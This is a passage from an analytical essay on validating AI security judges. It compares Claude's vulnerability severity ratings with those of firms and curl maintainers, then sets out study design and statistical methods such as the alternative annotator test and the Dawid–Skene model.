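| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| Claude: high | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Claude: medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Claude: low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Exact agreement was back up to 88.0%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. But firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%). When a firm and Claude disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three quarters of the time.

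Anthropic also reports that 97.9% of the ratings were within one level of each other, which is nearly meaningless here. Most of the findings were high, and "high" is next to both "critical" and "medium". A judge that rated every finding "high" without reading it would have been within one level of the firms 97.1% of the time. (Its exact agreement would have been 65%, so the 88% does show some skill.)

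Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical, firms kept 96% at those levels in the November table, compared with 69% of the valid ones in May. The main reason is probably that the November table includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public register of what it has reported or plans to report. By May, reviewers had already judged 493 findings to be real without confirming them as high or critical. The November table contains only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated lower. Unless firms later raised many of their ratings, most of the 493 are missing from the table.

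Some of the missing findings may be waiting because Anthropic reports the most severe bugs first. But the ledger has many medium findings, including 367 that Claude and a firm both rated medium, so a lower rating alone doesn't keep a finding out. Many of the missing findings may be duplicates or "won't fix" cases, which count as real but give Anthropic little reason to send a report. Others may never have received a severity rating from the firm. The 88% covers only findings that reached the ledger, so it is weak evidence of how often a firm would agree with a new rating from Claude.

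### Did the firms see Claude's ratings?

Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms were blind to Claude's severity rating, but two details hint that they were not. *About this dashboard* says the rating is recorded on the finding's main report before outside review, and the May update says reviewers reproduce the issue and then "re-assess" its severity. A firm could have received a version without the rating, but none of these documents mentions one.

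If the firms did see the ratings, some of the agreement could come from reviewers accepting a rating that seemed reasonable. A firm that thinks a bug is between medium and high may well leave it at "high" if the report already has that label. The CVSS users that Wunder and colleagues surveyed agreed with each other far less often, but the firms also had better evidence, including the code and a demonstration of each bug. Only a blinded comparison could show how much of the difference comes from that evidence and how much from a visible rating.

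The three sources may not use the same scale. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, complains in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives severity levels without the CVSS metric values behind them. Those values could show why two ratings differ.

### When maintainers decide

Maintainers lower Claude's ratings far more often than the firms in the November table did. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares the ledger's findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Maintainers therefore kept at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings at those levels.

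Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, which was probably small because only 202 entries on the ledger were marked fixed at the time. The comparison may also favor Claude. Maintainers usually supply a severity rating by publishing an advisory, so a finding they dismissed as an ordinary bug would normally have no rating to compare.

Curl's records include those dismissals. The project enrolled in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. Anthropic introduced it because people couldn't review findings as fast as models produced them. When *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced the service, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings.

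On 5 November curl received 45 vulnerability reports, one rated medium severity and 44 low, along with 23 findings that Claude had classed as ordinary bugs. Two weeks later Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, published the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

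Claude's success rate on these 45 reports depends almost entirely on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The report identified a real problem | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Curl accepted a vulnerability | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| Claude and curl chose the same severity, counting "none" as a level | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| The same, but only for confirmed vulnerabilities | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Claude and curl were within one level, counting "none" as a level | 45 of 45 (100%) |

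The first row is closest to Anthropic's definition of a true positive, and its 91% is not far from the firms' 94.2%. The last row gives full credit even to the report that had the problem backwards, because "low" is only one step from "none".

Running the code had settled most of the factual questions. Each report came with a way to reproduce the problem, and the maintainers agreed that 41 of the problems existed. The remaining disagreement was about how unlikely an attack has to be before a bug no longer counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

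Some of the gap arose because curl's maintainers had recently become stricter. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that the project labels a report "none" if the risk is absent or too small to count as low, and that anyone can challenge the decision. By November the maintainers were using that label more often. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received were "just a bug", compared with 80% of Claude's reports. If Anthropic had sent the same 45 reports a year earlier, the maintainers might have confirmed a few more.

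### A bug that curl fixed but would not call a vulnerability

An older dispute shows how curl distinguishes vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and a certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `shop.example.com`. A bug made curl also accept this certificate for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot. An attacker could in principle use this to impersonate a site. But `.example.com` is not a legal internet name, so the victim's computer would need a special local setting to find it, and the attacker would also need a suitable certificate.

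Curl fixed the bug in December 2025 and refused to give it a CVE identifier. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which sided with curl in June 2026. Stenberg (2026) calls such problems "lower than LOW" in *a CVE dispute*. Every CVE for curl prompts security teams around the world to check and update their software, and Stenberg argues that maintainers should take this work into account.

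Neither Claude nor a security firm bears that burden. A firm that calls the certificate bug a low-severity vulnerability has not made a factual mistake, and the curl project does not deny that the bug was real. The two disagree about what the label is for. A judge that matched curl's verdicts might not match another project's, and the same problem arises with severity scores from a single organization.

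The curl project also rejects CVSS as a "broken system" in its disclosure policy and uses its own four severity levels. It rates a flaw "low" when exploiting or triggering it is truly hard or unlikely. Under CVSS, a flaw that is difficult to exploit can still score high if the damage is severe, so even a judge that applied CVSS perfectly would often disagree with curl's ratings.

Maintainers are not neutral referees either. Under the timelines in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 Anthropic will normally publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds that it will generally accept the maintainer's view when the two disagree on severity. A lower rating therefore gives the maintainer an extra two weeks. (This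 doesn't affect curl's 45 reports, because the new timelines exclude findings without human review.)

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck is the best-known critic of Anthropic's figures. In its post *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity argues that the ledger and curl's experience both cast doubt on the 94.2%. Garrity reports that, of 34 published reports, curl had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

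*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) attributes this count to Stenberg, who had discussed the 45 reports on LinkedIn on 6 November. The count was interim because curl was still publishing and assessing the reports. In Stenberg's final account, curl did not classify 40 of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, a rejection rate of 89%. VulnCheck's post had suggested a rate of 76%, which was based on the 25 reports assessed by then. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities fell from six to five. Either curl reversed its decision on one, or the earlier count included a report from somebody else.

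VulnCheck is right that curl's verdicts are hard to reconcile with a casual reading of "94.2% true positives", but the verdicts don't show that the figure is wrong. No outside firm had reviewed the reports curl received, and nearly all were low-severity findings, which Anthropic seldom sends to the firms first. More importantly, 36 of the 40 reports that curl rejected described real bugs, and the firms could have counted many of those as true positives under their definition.

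VulnCheck also points to 1,654 duplicates (1,670 in a table in the same post) and 419 withdrawn findings on the ledger. Garrity interprets the duplicates as bugs that other people found while Anthropic's reports were waiting. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because *About this dashboard* defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Withdrawn entries are not necessarily mistakes, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the finding and the edited version gets a new entry.

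The duplicates make up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries and are still a serious problem for maintainers. When Anthropic removed them from its counts, the number of reports it had sent directly fell, among other totals, but the number reported after outside review did not. Most of the duplicates were therefore probably in unreviewed reports. If so, the 94.2% is largely unaffected, but some maintainers had to work out for themselves that they had received the same bug twice.

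The most prominent criticism is that only 217 findings on the ledger are marked fixed. The dashboard lists 629 as patched, and Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two numbers. Neither is a good measure of accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges that patches lag behind discoveries, although it considers them a more reliable sign of impact than the firms' confirmations. Curl's case suggests that a patch is also poor evidence of a vulnerability. Within two weeks, the project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, most of which it considered ordinary bugs.

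Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but its dashboard already addressed part of the criticism. There, Anthropic warns that findings sent directly to maintainers may include false positives, and that the firms may make mistakes. It also says that maintainers often have project-specific severity rules that Claude can't see, so one maintainer may rate a finding critical and another may rate it low. Anthropic believes the firms give lower ratings than Claude because they take these rules into account.

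That explanation is plausible and easy to test. Anthropic could give Claude each project's written security policy and see whether its ratings move closer to the maintainers'. Under curl's public policy, for example, a flaw that users would notice in basic testing is unlikely to be rated above low. If Claude's ratings stayed just as high with such rules in hand, missing context would not be the main cause.

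### Figures from other programmes

Other AI vulnerability programmes publish too little for a proper comparison. AISLE (2026), a security company, announced that its analyzer had found six of curl's CVEs, but a count of accepted reports doesn't show how many curl rejected. Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives neither rate.

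The nearest comparison is an earlier test on curl in May 2026, when Mythos Preview produced five findings. Garrity, citing Stenberg, counts one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* notes that some experts took this as a sign of curl's security rather than the model's weakness. In November, only 4 of 45 reports failed to identify a real problem. Five findings are too few to establish a trend, but the two tests fit Stenberg's comment in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports are now "typically accurate and correct". The share that curl accepted as vulnerabilities did not improve: it was one in five in May and one in nine in November.

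## How should a study choose its code, reviewers and questions?

A reasonable study of a judge that gives open verdicts would use 300 pieces of code, with three security reviewers each spending 20 minutes on every piece. That takes 300 hours of reviewers' time. If the definition of "vulnerable" is vague, the reviewers will spend much of that time answering different questions from one another, so the researchers should settle the definition before the reviews begin.

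### Start with the decision

A judge that is good enough for one job can be dangerous in another. If it selects which code changes a security engineer reads, a false alarm wastes perhaps 15 minutes, while a missed flaw may reach customers. If it scores a benchmark, both errors distort the results without exposing a system to attack.

If a study puts rough numbers on how bad the two errors are, reviewers also know how strict to be. Suppose a team considers a missed flaw nine times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability that some code is vulnerable. Calling the code secure then has an expected loss of 9p, and calling it vulnerable has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 10%, so reviewers should answer "vulnerable" whenever they think p is higher. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but even a rough threshold might have narrowed the gap in strictness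 between the reviewers in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*.

The study should also test the answer that people will act on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates only its judges' final labels, each of which combines several smaller decisions. Most of those decisions could be right but combined incorrectly. If a judge votes several times on each program, as in *CIPHER*, researchers should compare the majority vote with the reviewers' answers.

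### Write down the attacker and the definition

A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can already do. For `find_invoice`, the threat model and definition might read:

- The attacker has an ordinary customer account and can send any text through the public web form. They can't read the server's files or log in to the database.
- A function is vulnerable if this attacker could use it, in the program's default configuration, to read or change another customer's data or to stop the service.
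- If both a function and its caller could have blocked the attack, the fault lies with the function that performs the dangerous operation.
- Answer "vulnerable" if you think the chance of a working attack is above 10%.

Reviewers and the judge should receive exactly the same text, and the study's results apply only to the rules in it.

Clearer rules can greatly improve agreement between reviewers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each judged whether Cold War policy advice discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Krippendorff's alpha among the three was about 0.27, and it rose to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more often, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. Some of the gain may not carry over to new texts, because the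 same three researchers labelled the same texts again.

A pilot on 20 or 30 items that won't appear in the main study is a good way to find unclear rules, especially if reviewers explain their answers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on tutoring transcripts. Experts labelled cases on which several models disagreed and gave their reasons, and a model used these to rewrite an early set of instructions. Models following the new instructions matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions experts spent six months developing. The experts already knew the task well, so a new team might gain less from a few hours of this work.

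Whatever reviewers agree on during the pilot has to go into the written definition, or they will apply rules that the judge wasn't given. The researchers should then freeze the definition, along with the judge's version, prompt and settings. If they keep adjusting the prompt after seeing the main results, the judge's score will partly reflect that tuning.

### Choosing the code

The code should come from the setting where the judge will be used. A team that plans to check its own Python changes learns little from testing the judge on old C functions with famous bugs. But a random sample of ordinary code contains few vulnerabilities. In *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of C and C++ functions that language models wrote for real projects, 7.2% of the functions were labelled vulnerable. At that rate, 300 random functions would include only about 22 vulnerable ones, too few to measure precisely what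 share the judge misses.

Researchers can oversample rare and contested cases, provided they record each item's chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage version, in which the judge scores every item and people score a subsample drawn with known probabilities. The subsample includes a larger share of the kinds of item for which the judge's scores poorly predict human scores.

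In the invented example below, the judge and two other models assess 20,000 functions. The researchers sort the functions by the three verdicts and sample at random within each group:

| Models' verdicts | Functions | Sampled | Weight | Reviewers call vulnerable | Judge agrees with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "secure" | 16,500 | 150 | 110 | 3 | 147 |
| Split | 2,500 | 100 | 25 | 45 | 65 |
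| All "vulnerable" | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The weight is the number of functions in the group divided by the number sampled, so each sampled function in the top row represents 110 functions. Weighting raises the judge's agreement with reviewers from 84% (252 of 300 functions) to 93% and lowers the apparent share of vulnerable code from 29% to 11%. The unweighted figures describe the sample, which contains a much larger share of difficult code than the company normally produces.

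The judge missed all three vulnerable functions in the top row, which represent about 330 in the full collection. A study that sent reviewers only the contested functions would never find them. The estimate of 330 is also very imprecise, because one more vulnerable function in the sample would add 110 to it. Sampling only a few functions from this group to save money would therefore be a mistake.

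Several models can all miss items that people would dispute. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models at checking sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. In one benchmark, a panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, while people contested 5.5%.

Finally, the judge's training data should not contain the answers. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* includes vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers from 2025 and 2026, which helps if the judge's training data ends earlier. The date the flaw became public matters more than the age of the code, because a model may have been trained on the code before anyone had reported the flaw. Private code is safer still, and the study needs to block searches by any judge with internet access.

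### Do experts disagree where models do?

Sampling more of the contested functions makes sense only if models and people tend to disagree about the same functions. The best evidence that they do comes from political and social texts. Nakamura and colleagues took one classification task from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same written rules to 13 language models and three PhD students. They call the models and people "observationally equivalent" because models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and because the texts that divided the models also divided the people.

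They also recruited five subject experts with PhDs for two of the tasks. Two experts judged whether United Nations speeches treated climate change as a security issue, and three judged whether World Bank loan conditions concerned fiscal policy. Each expert labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they disagreed most. The table gives agreement within each group:

| Assessors | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models disagreed most |
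|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The experts' percentages come from only 40 texts. If every expert labelled every text, the percentages imply that the experts disagreed on 2 of the 20 easier texts and on 8 to 11 of the 20 harder ones. The difference is probably real, since the three PhD students showed a similar pattern across all 14 tasks. But the experts labelled only texts from the two extremes.

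For code, two further conditions would have to hold. First, models would have to disagree mainly because a case is debatable, rather than because they differ in skill or strictness. Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, which would deal with the weakest ones. Second, models would have to notice the flaws that divide experts. They may miss some because a vulnerability can depend on a caller in another file, whereas a reader of a political speech sees the whole passage. If every model misses a flaw, they will all agree that the code is secure.

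The closest evidence about code comes from *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024). Across ten tasks, such as rating code summaries, models tended to agree more with people on the tasks where the models agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.65). This shows which tasks are difficult for models, but not which functions within a task will divide security experts.

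A validation study can use its own data to test the assumption that reviewers disagree more often on functions where the models disagreed. If they don't, the extra contested functions were a poor use of reviewers' time, but the weighted results remain valid.

### Choosing and blinding the reviewers

Reviewers should have done the kind of work that the judge will do, and the study should report how long they did it and in which programming languages. Years of experience predicted little in the experiments with planted flaws, so a few known vulnerabilities are also worth including in the pilot to see whether the reviewers find them.

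Each item needs at least three independent answers. With two, a disagreement doesn't show which answer is unusual. Three answers also let a study leave out one reviewer at a time and check whether the judge matches the others as well as that reviewer does. The alternative annotator test is based on this comparison and requires at least three people, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). *AltRA-Test* (2026), a version for studies in which different people label different items, recommends at least 100 items. It used three annotations per item. In six cases a model failed with three annotations and passed with ten, but all six were very close to the pass mark.

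Reviewers and the judge also need the same evidence. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), three people with security knowledge classified known flaws using the same descriptions, advisories, patches and code as the model. Reviewers in *LLMVul*, by contrast, saw only the body of each function and a suspected type of weakness. They reached a kappa of 0.79, but they may have agreed because they made the same assumptions about callers they couldn't see. If the judge can search the whole project or run the program, reviewers should be able to as well.

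Reviewers should not see the judge's answer, one another's answers or where the code came from. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, hid the judge's scores, the model's identity and the experimental condition from its three raters. In a security study, reviewers who know that a function came from a list of CVEs will keep looking until they find a flaw.

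Some researchers deliberately show experts the judge's verdict. *RobustMAD* (2026), which tests models that detect anomalies, gave experts the judge's score and explanation for 370 answers and asked only whether they agreed. The paper acknowledges that scoring blind would reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, but rejects blind scoring because experts would have had to give five related scores per answer. That objection is much weaker for code, where reviewers spend most of their time reading the program and only seconds giving a verdict.

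Reviewers should also see some items twice, several weeks apart and without being told. Thirty repeats among 300 items would roughly show how often reviewers contradict themselves, as CVSS users often did. The judge should assess the same 30 items again with the same prompt and settings.

### Yes, no or "it depends"

If a form offers only "vulnerable" and "secure", a reviewer who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loses information that no later analysis can recover. For example, if 60% of reviewers answer "vulnerable", all the reviewers may be certain of their answers and truly disagree, or they may all find both answers reasonable and 60% happened to pick "vulnerable".

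Requiring raters to pick one answer can make the wrong judge look best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models as judges on 11 tasks, including rating toxicity and factual consistency. They scored the models against these forced choices and against "response sets", in which a rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

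The researchers collected response sets from the models but simulated those from people, because existing datasets contained only forced choices. In the simulations, they varied how often someone who had answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", using the models to set the range of plausible values. The experiments, none of which involved code, therefore show that forced choices can badly mislead a study, but not how often they do.

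The simplest remedy is another answer with a precise definition. For code, the options could be:

| Answer | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The attack works in every deployment that the threat model allows |
| Secure | It works in none of them |
| Depends on deployment | It works in some, and the reviewer states the condition |
| Cannot decide | The evidence is insufficient, and the reviewer states what is missing |

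The answer "depends on deployment" is most useful for libraries, whose authors don't control how other programs call them. The Django flaw, for example, mattered only if a developer passed untrusted input to one particular feature. Reviewers should rarely need this answer for a finished product with a detailed threat model. If they choose it often, the threat model probably leaves something out.

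The answer "cannot decide" separates gaps in the evidence from real differences between deployments. The annotation guide in *Trusting the Tool* similarly tells annotators to write a question mark and a comment when they are unsure. Requiring reviewers to state the condition or the missing evidence also discourages them from using these answers to avoid difficult code.

The judge needs the same four options, so that people who use its verdicts can decide what to do with "depends". A team that checks code before release might treat it as "vulnerable", while a benchmark could report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest for ambiguous texts. If 20 of 100 programs are vulnerable and another 15 depend on deployment, the vulnerable share is between 20% and 35%.

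Extra answer options need not make a study more expensive. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting one rating per item on a fully defined task worked as well for selecting judges as collecting three on a vague one. That is a good reason to spend time on definitions, but one rating per item can't measure how much reviewers disagree. Researchers who already have yes-or-no labels can collect both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items, then use them to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

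### Settling disputes and running the code

Adjudication should begin only after every reviewer has submitted an answer, and the study must keep the original answers. *CheckerBench* calculated agreement from its 1,800 original labels and found that the annotators split on 57 of 600 items. If a study keeps only the agreed labels, nobody can calculate its agreement ceiling, and every item looks equally certain.

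Adjudication can change many of a reviewer's labels. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), one person classified 1,200 security incidents. The reviewer's blind labels differed from the consensus of several models 75% of the time, but in the final labels the reviewer overrode that consensus on only 553 incidents (46%). If both figures cover all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer on at least about 340. The models may have been right, or the reviewer may have deferred to them, and it is hard to tell which without a second reviewer.

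If a study uses open verdicts, reviewers should then consider the flaws that others reported, in case they missed any. This second round should include the judge's findings, so that the judge can get credit for real flaws the reviewers missed. It should also hide who reported each flaw, so that reviewers can't dismiss a report merely because a model wrote it.

The adjudicator should record why reviewers disagreed, for instance because one overlooked a line or read the definition differently. Disputes about the definition should stay in the data, marked as unresolved, because a forced label would only record the adjudicator's preference.

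Executable checks provide some answers that don't depend on the reviewers' opinions. The researchers could choose 60 of the 300 items at random in advance and try to exploit every flaw that anyone reports in them. Choosing the items that look easiest to test would favour crashes and memory errors. Zhang and Chen spent less than $2 per function on their testing agent, so the computing cost need not be high. But their agent was given the fixes, and a person would still have to check its evidence. The agent should use a different model from the judge, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

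*KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a simple rule with a judge that marks answers to mathematics problems. The rule could usually mark an answer when the correct one was a whole number, and the judge agreed with it on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. The judge was more lenient than the rule in 351 of the 483 disagreements, although the paper reports no systematic tendency in them. A security study should also report the direction of such errors, because a lenient judge accepts vulnerable code. High agreement on whole-number answers is also weak evidence of how well a judge marks harder ones.

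### What 300 hours buys

The full plan needs 900 answers (300 items × 3 reviewers), which take 300 hours at 20 minutes each. Repeating 30 items adds 30 hours. A second round on 60 items, at 10 minutes per reviewer, adds another 30. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that paid experienced programmers $60 an hour to rate summaries of code. At that rate the first round costs $18,000, and security specialists may well charge more.

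Twenty minutes is slightly more than the 15 that Risse and colleagues allowed themselves per function, and they had the fix to guide them. Large or unfamiliar projects could easily take longer. A team with only 100 hours has several options:

| Plan for 100 hours | Vulnerable functions in a random sample at 7.2% | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, three reviewers | About 7 | Precision, especially about missed flaws |
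| 150 items, two reviewers | About 11 | A majority answer, and any way to tell which reviewer is unusual |
| 300 items, one reviewer | About 22 | Any measure of disagreement between reviewers |
| 60 items with three reviewers and 120 with one | About 13 | Precision about reviewer disagreement, which rests on 60 items |

Research differs on how to divide such a budget. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under certain assumptions, a large budget can be better spent on more items than on relabelling the same ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that taking account of each rater's habits raised the best number of raters per item, in one dataset from 40 to 100, which is more than any security study could afford.

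For a first validation, 100 items with three reviewers is probably the best of the four plans, because the judge's score is hard to interpret without a measure of reviewer disagreement. The mixed plan is better if an earlier study has measured that disagreement on similar code.

Asking only whether a finding matches a known flaw can save more time than any of these plans. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, people took a median of 4.2 minutes to classify each known flaw. If matching is about as quick, three reviewers could each assess all 300 items in about 63 hours combined. The result would not show how well the judge finds flaws that nobody has pointed out, but many teams only need a judge for matching.

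## How should the results be analysed and reported?

The same validation data can help answer three questions, each of which needs its own method: whether a judge could replace a reviewer, how accurate its verdicts are, and what proportion of a set of code is insecure. A judge that calls every function secure can even pass a test of whether it could replace a reviewer.

| Question | Method | Main assumption |
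|---|---|---|
| Can the judge replace a reviewer? | Alternative annotator test | The reviewers' shared opinion is the right standard |
| How accurate are the judge and the reviewers? | Dawid–Skene model | Assessors make their mistakes independently |
| How much of the code is insecure? | Rogan–Gladen correction | The judge's error rates are the same on the code that people checked and on the rest |
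| How much of the code is insecure? | Prediction-powered inference | People checked a random sample of the code |

### Can the judge replace a reviewer?

The judge should have to meet the standard that the reviewers themselves meet. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. With three reviewers, A, B and C, it works as follows:

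1. Leave out A. For each function, count how many of the other two gave the judge's answer and how many gave A's answer.
2. Give the judge a point if its count is at least as high as A's, and give A a point if A's count is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie.
3. Average the points over all functions and subtract the judge's average from A's.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether this gap is smaller than a chosen allowance. If it is, the judge beats A.
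5. Do the same for B and C, with stricter significance thresholds because three tests give three chances of a false success. (Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure for this.)
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers, which here means two of the three.

With yes-or-no verdicts, a function affects the gap only if B and C agree and the judge and A differ. If that happens on 20 of 100 functions, and B and C side with A on 12 and with the judge on 8, the gap is 0.04 in A's favour. The judge then beats A with an allowance of 0.2 (p is about 0.0003) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p is about 0.09).

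The choice of allowance therefore matters a great deal. It exists because a judge is cheaper than a person, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth using. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. These values give the judge the most leeway when it replaces the most expensive people, which is a problem in security because a reviewer's hourly rate has no bearing on the harm from a missed flaw. Researchers can choose another value if they justify it, for example by the harm that mistakes would cause, and 0.1 or less seems more sensible for a judge that will work unsupervised.

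Rare vulnerabilities cause a worse problem. If all three reviewers call the same 7 of 100 functions vulnerable, a judge that calls everything secure trails each of them by 0.07 and passes with an allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues recognise this weakness and offer a version of their test that gives each class of answer equal total weight. The gap then becomes 0.5 and the judge fails. A security study should use this version unless vulnerable and secure code are about equally common in its sample.

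The test also rewards agreement with the majority, since Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge for categorical answers always gives the reviewers' majority answer. Passing therefore shows that the judge can do a reviewer's job about as well as the reviewers do, but it may make the same mistakes.

Some teams have access to only one security expert. Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting people with less expertise and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than they do. This is practical, but weak recruits will make almost any judge look good, so the study has to describe the recruits.

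*AltRA-Test* is the version for studies in which different people review different functions. It draws three human answers per function, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.60 for the people, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha for the mixed panel may fall to 0.56. The test repeats this on resampled functions, and the judge passes only if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of the samples.

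The best evidence for this method comes from a set of images with known correct labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But when people hardly agree, even a bad judge can do little to lower their agreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1, so *AltRA-Test* recommends the method only where alpha is at least 0.2. The panel of CVSS users had a kappa of about 0.09 on severity levels, so passing against such a panel would be very weak evidence that a judge is good.

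### How accurate are the judge and the reviewers?

When the right answers are unknown, the Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates them together with each assessor's error rates. For yes-or-no verdicts, its parameters are the share of code that is vulnerable and each assessor's sensitivity (the share of vulnerable code the assessor flags) and specificity (the share of secure code the assessor clears). Reviewers can therefore differ in strictness, unlike in the simple error model behind the agreement ceiling.

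The calculation usually starts by treating the majority answers as correct and working out how often each assessor was wrong. It then uses these error rates to calculate how likely each function is to be vulnerable, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose 30% of functions are vulnerable. Reviewer A finds 60% of flaws and wrongly flags only 2% of secure functions, while B and C each find 50% and wrongly flag 10%. If only A flags a function, the two explanations have these probabilities:

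vulnerable, and B and C missed it: 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.045

secure, and A raised a false alarm: 0.70 × 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.011

The function is therefore about 80% likely to be vulnerable, even though two of the three reviewers called it secure. This kind of estimate is useful for flaws that most reviewers miss.

At least three assessors are necessary. Yes-or-no answers from two assessors provide three independent proportions, which are too few to estimate the model's five unknowns. Three assessors provide seven proportions for seven unknowns, leaving none to test the model's assumptions.

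RiskyPy has two reviewers and a judge, which is barely enough to fit the model to its 50 programs. The model estimates that 47% of the programs are insecure, that each reviewer is right about 80% of the time, and that the judge is right about 89% of the time. The judge's higher figure mostly reflects the voting, so it is weak evidence that the judge is better than the reviewers. The reviewers disagreed on 17 programs, and the judge's answer decided the majority on each of them. The judge could be outvoted only on the five programs where it disagreed with both reviewers. The fit also gives the second reviewer a sensitivity of 100%, which is not credible. It is safer to estimate the answers from at least three reviewers and then score the judge against those answers.

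The model's main weakness is that it assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. In the earlier invented example, every reviewer missed the same subtle flaw in 20 of 100 programs. Suppose another 30 programs have more obvious flaws, which each reviewer finds 95% of the time. The reviewers' true sensitivity is 57%, but the model would estimate it at about 95% because it would treat the 20 unanimous "secure" verdicts as correct. A judge that found all 50 flaws would appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would make the model's estimates look more certain without correcting them.

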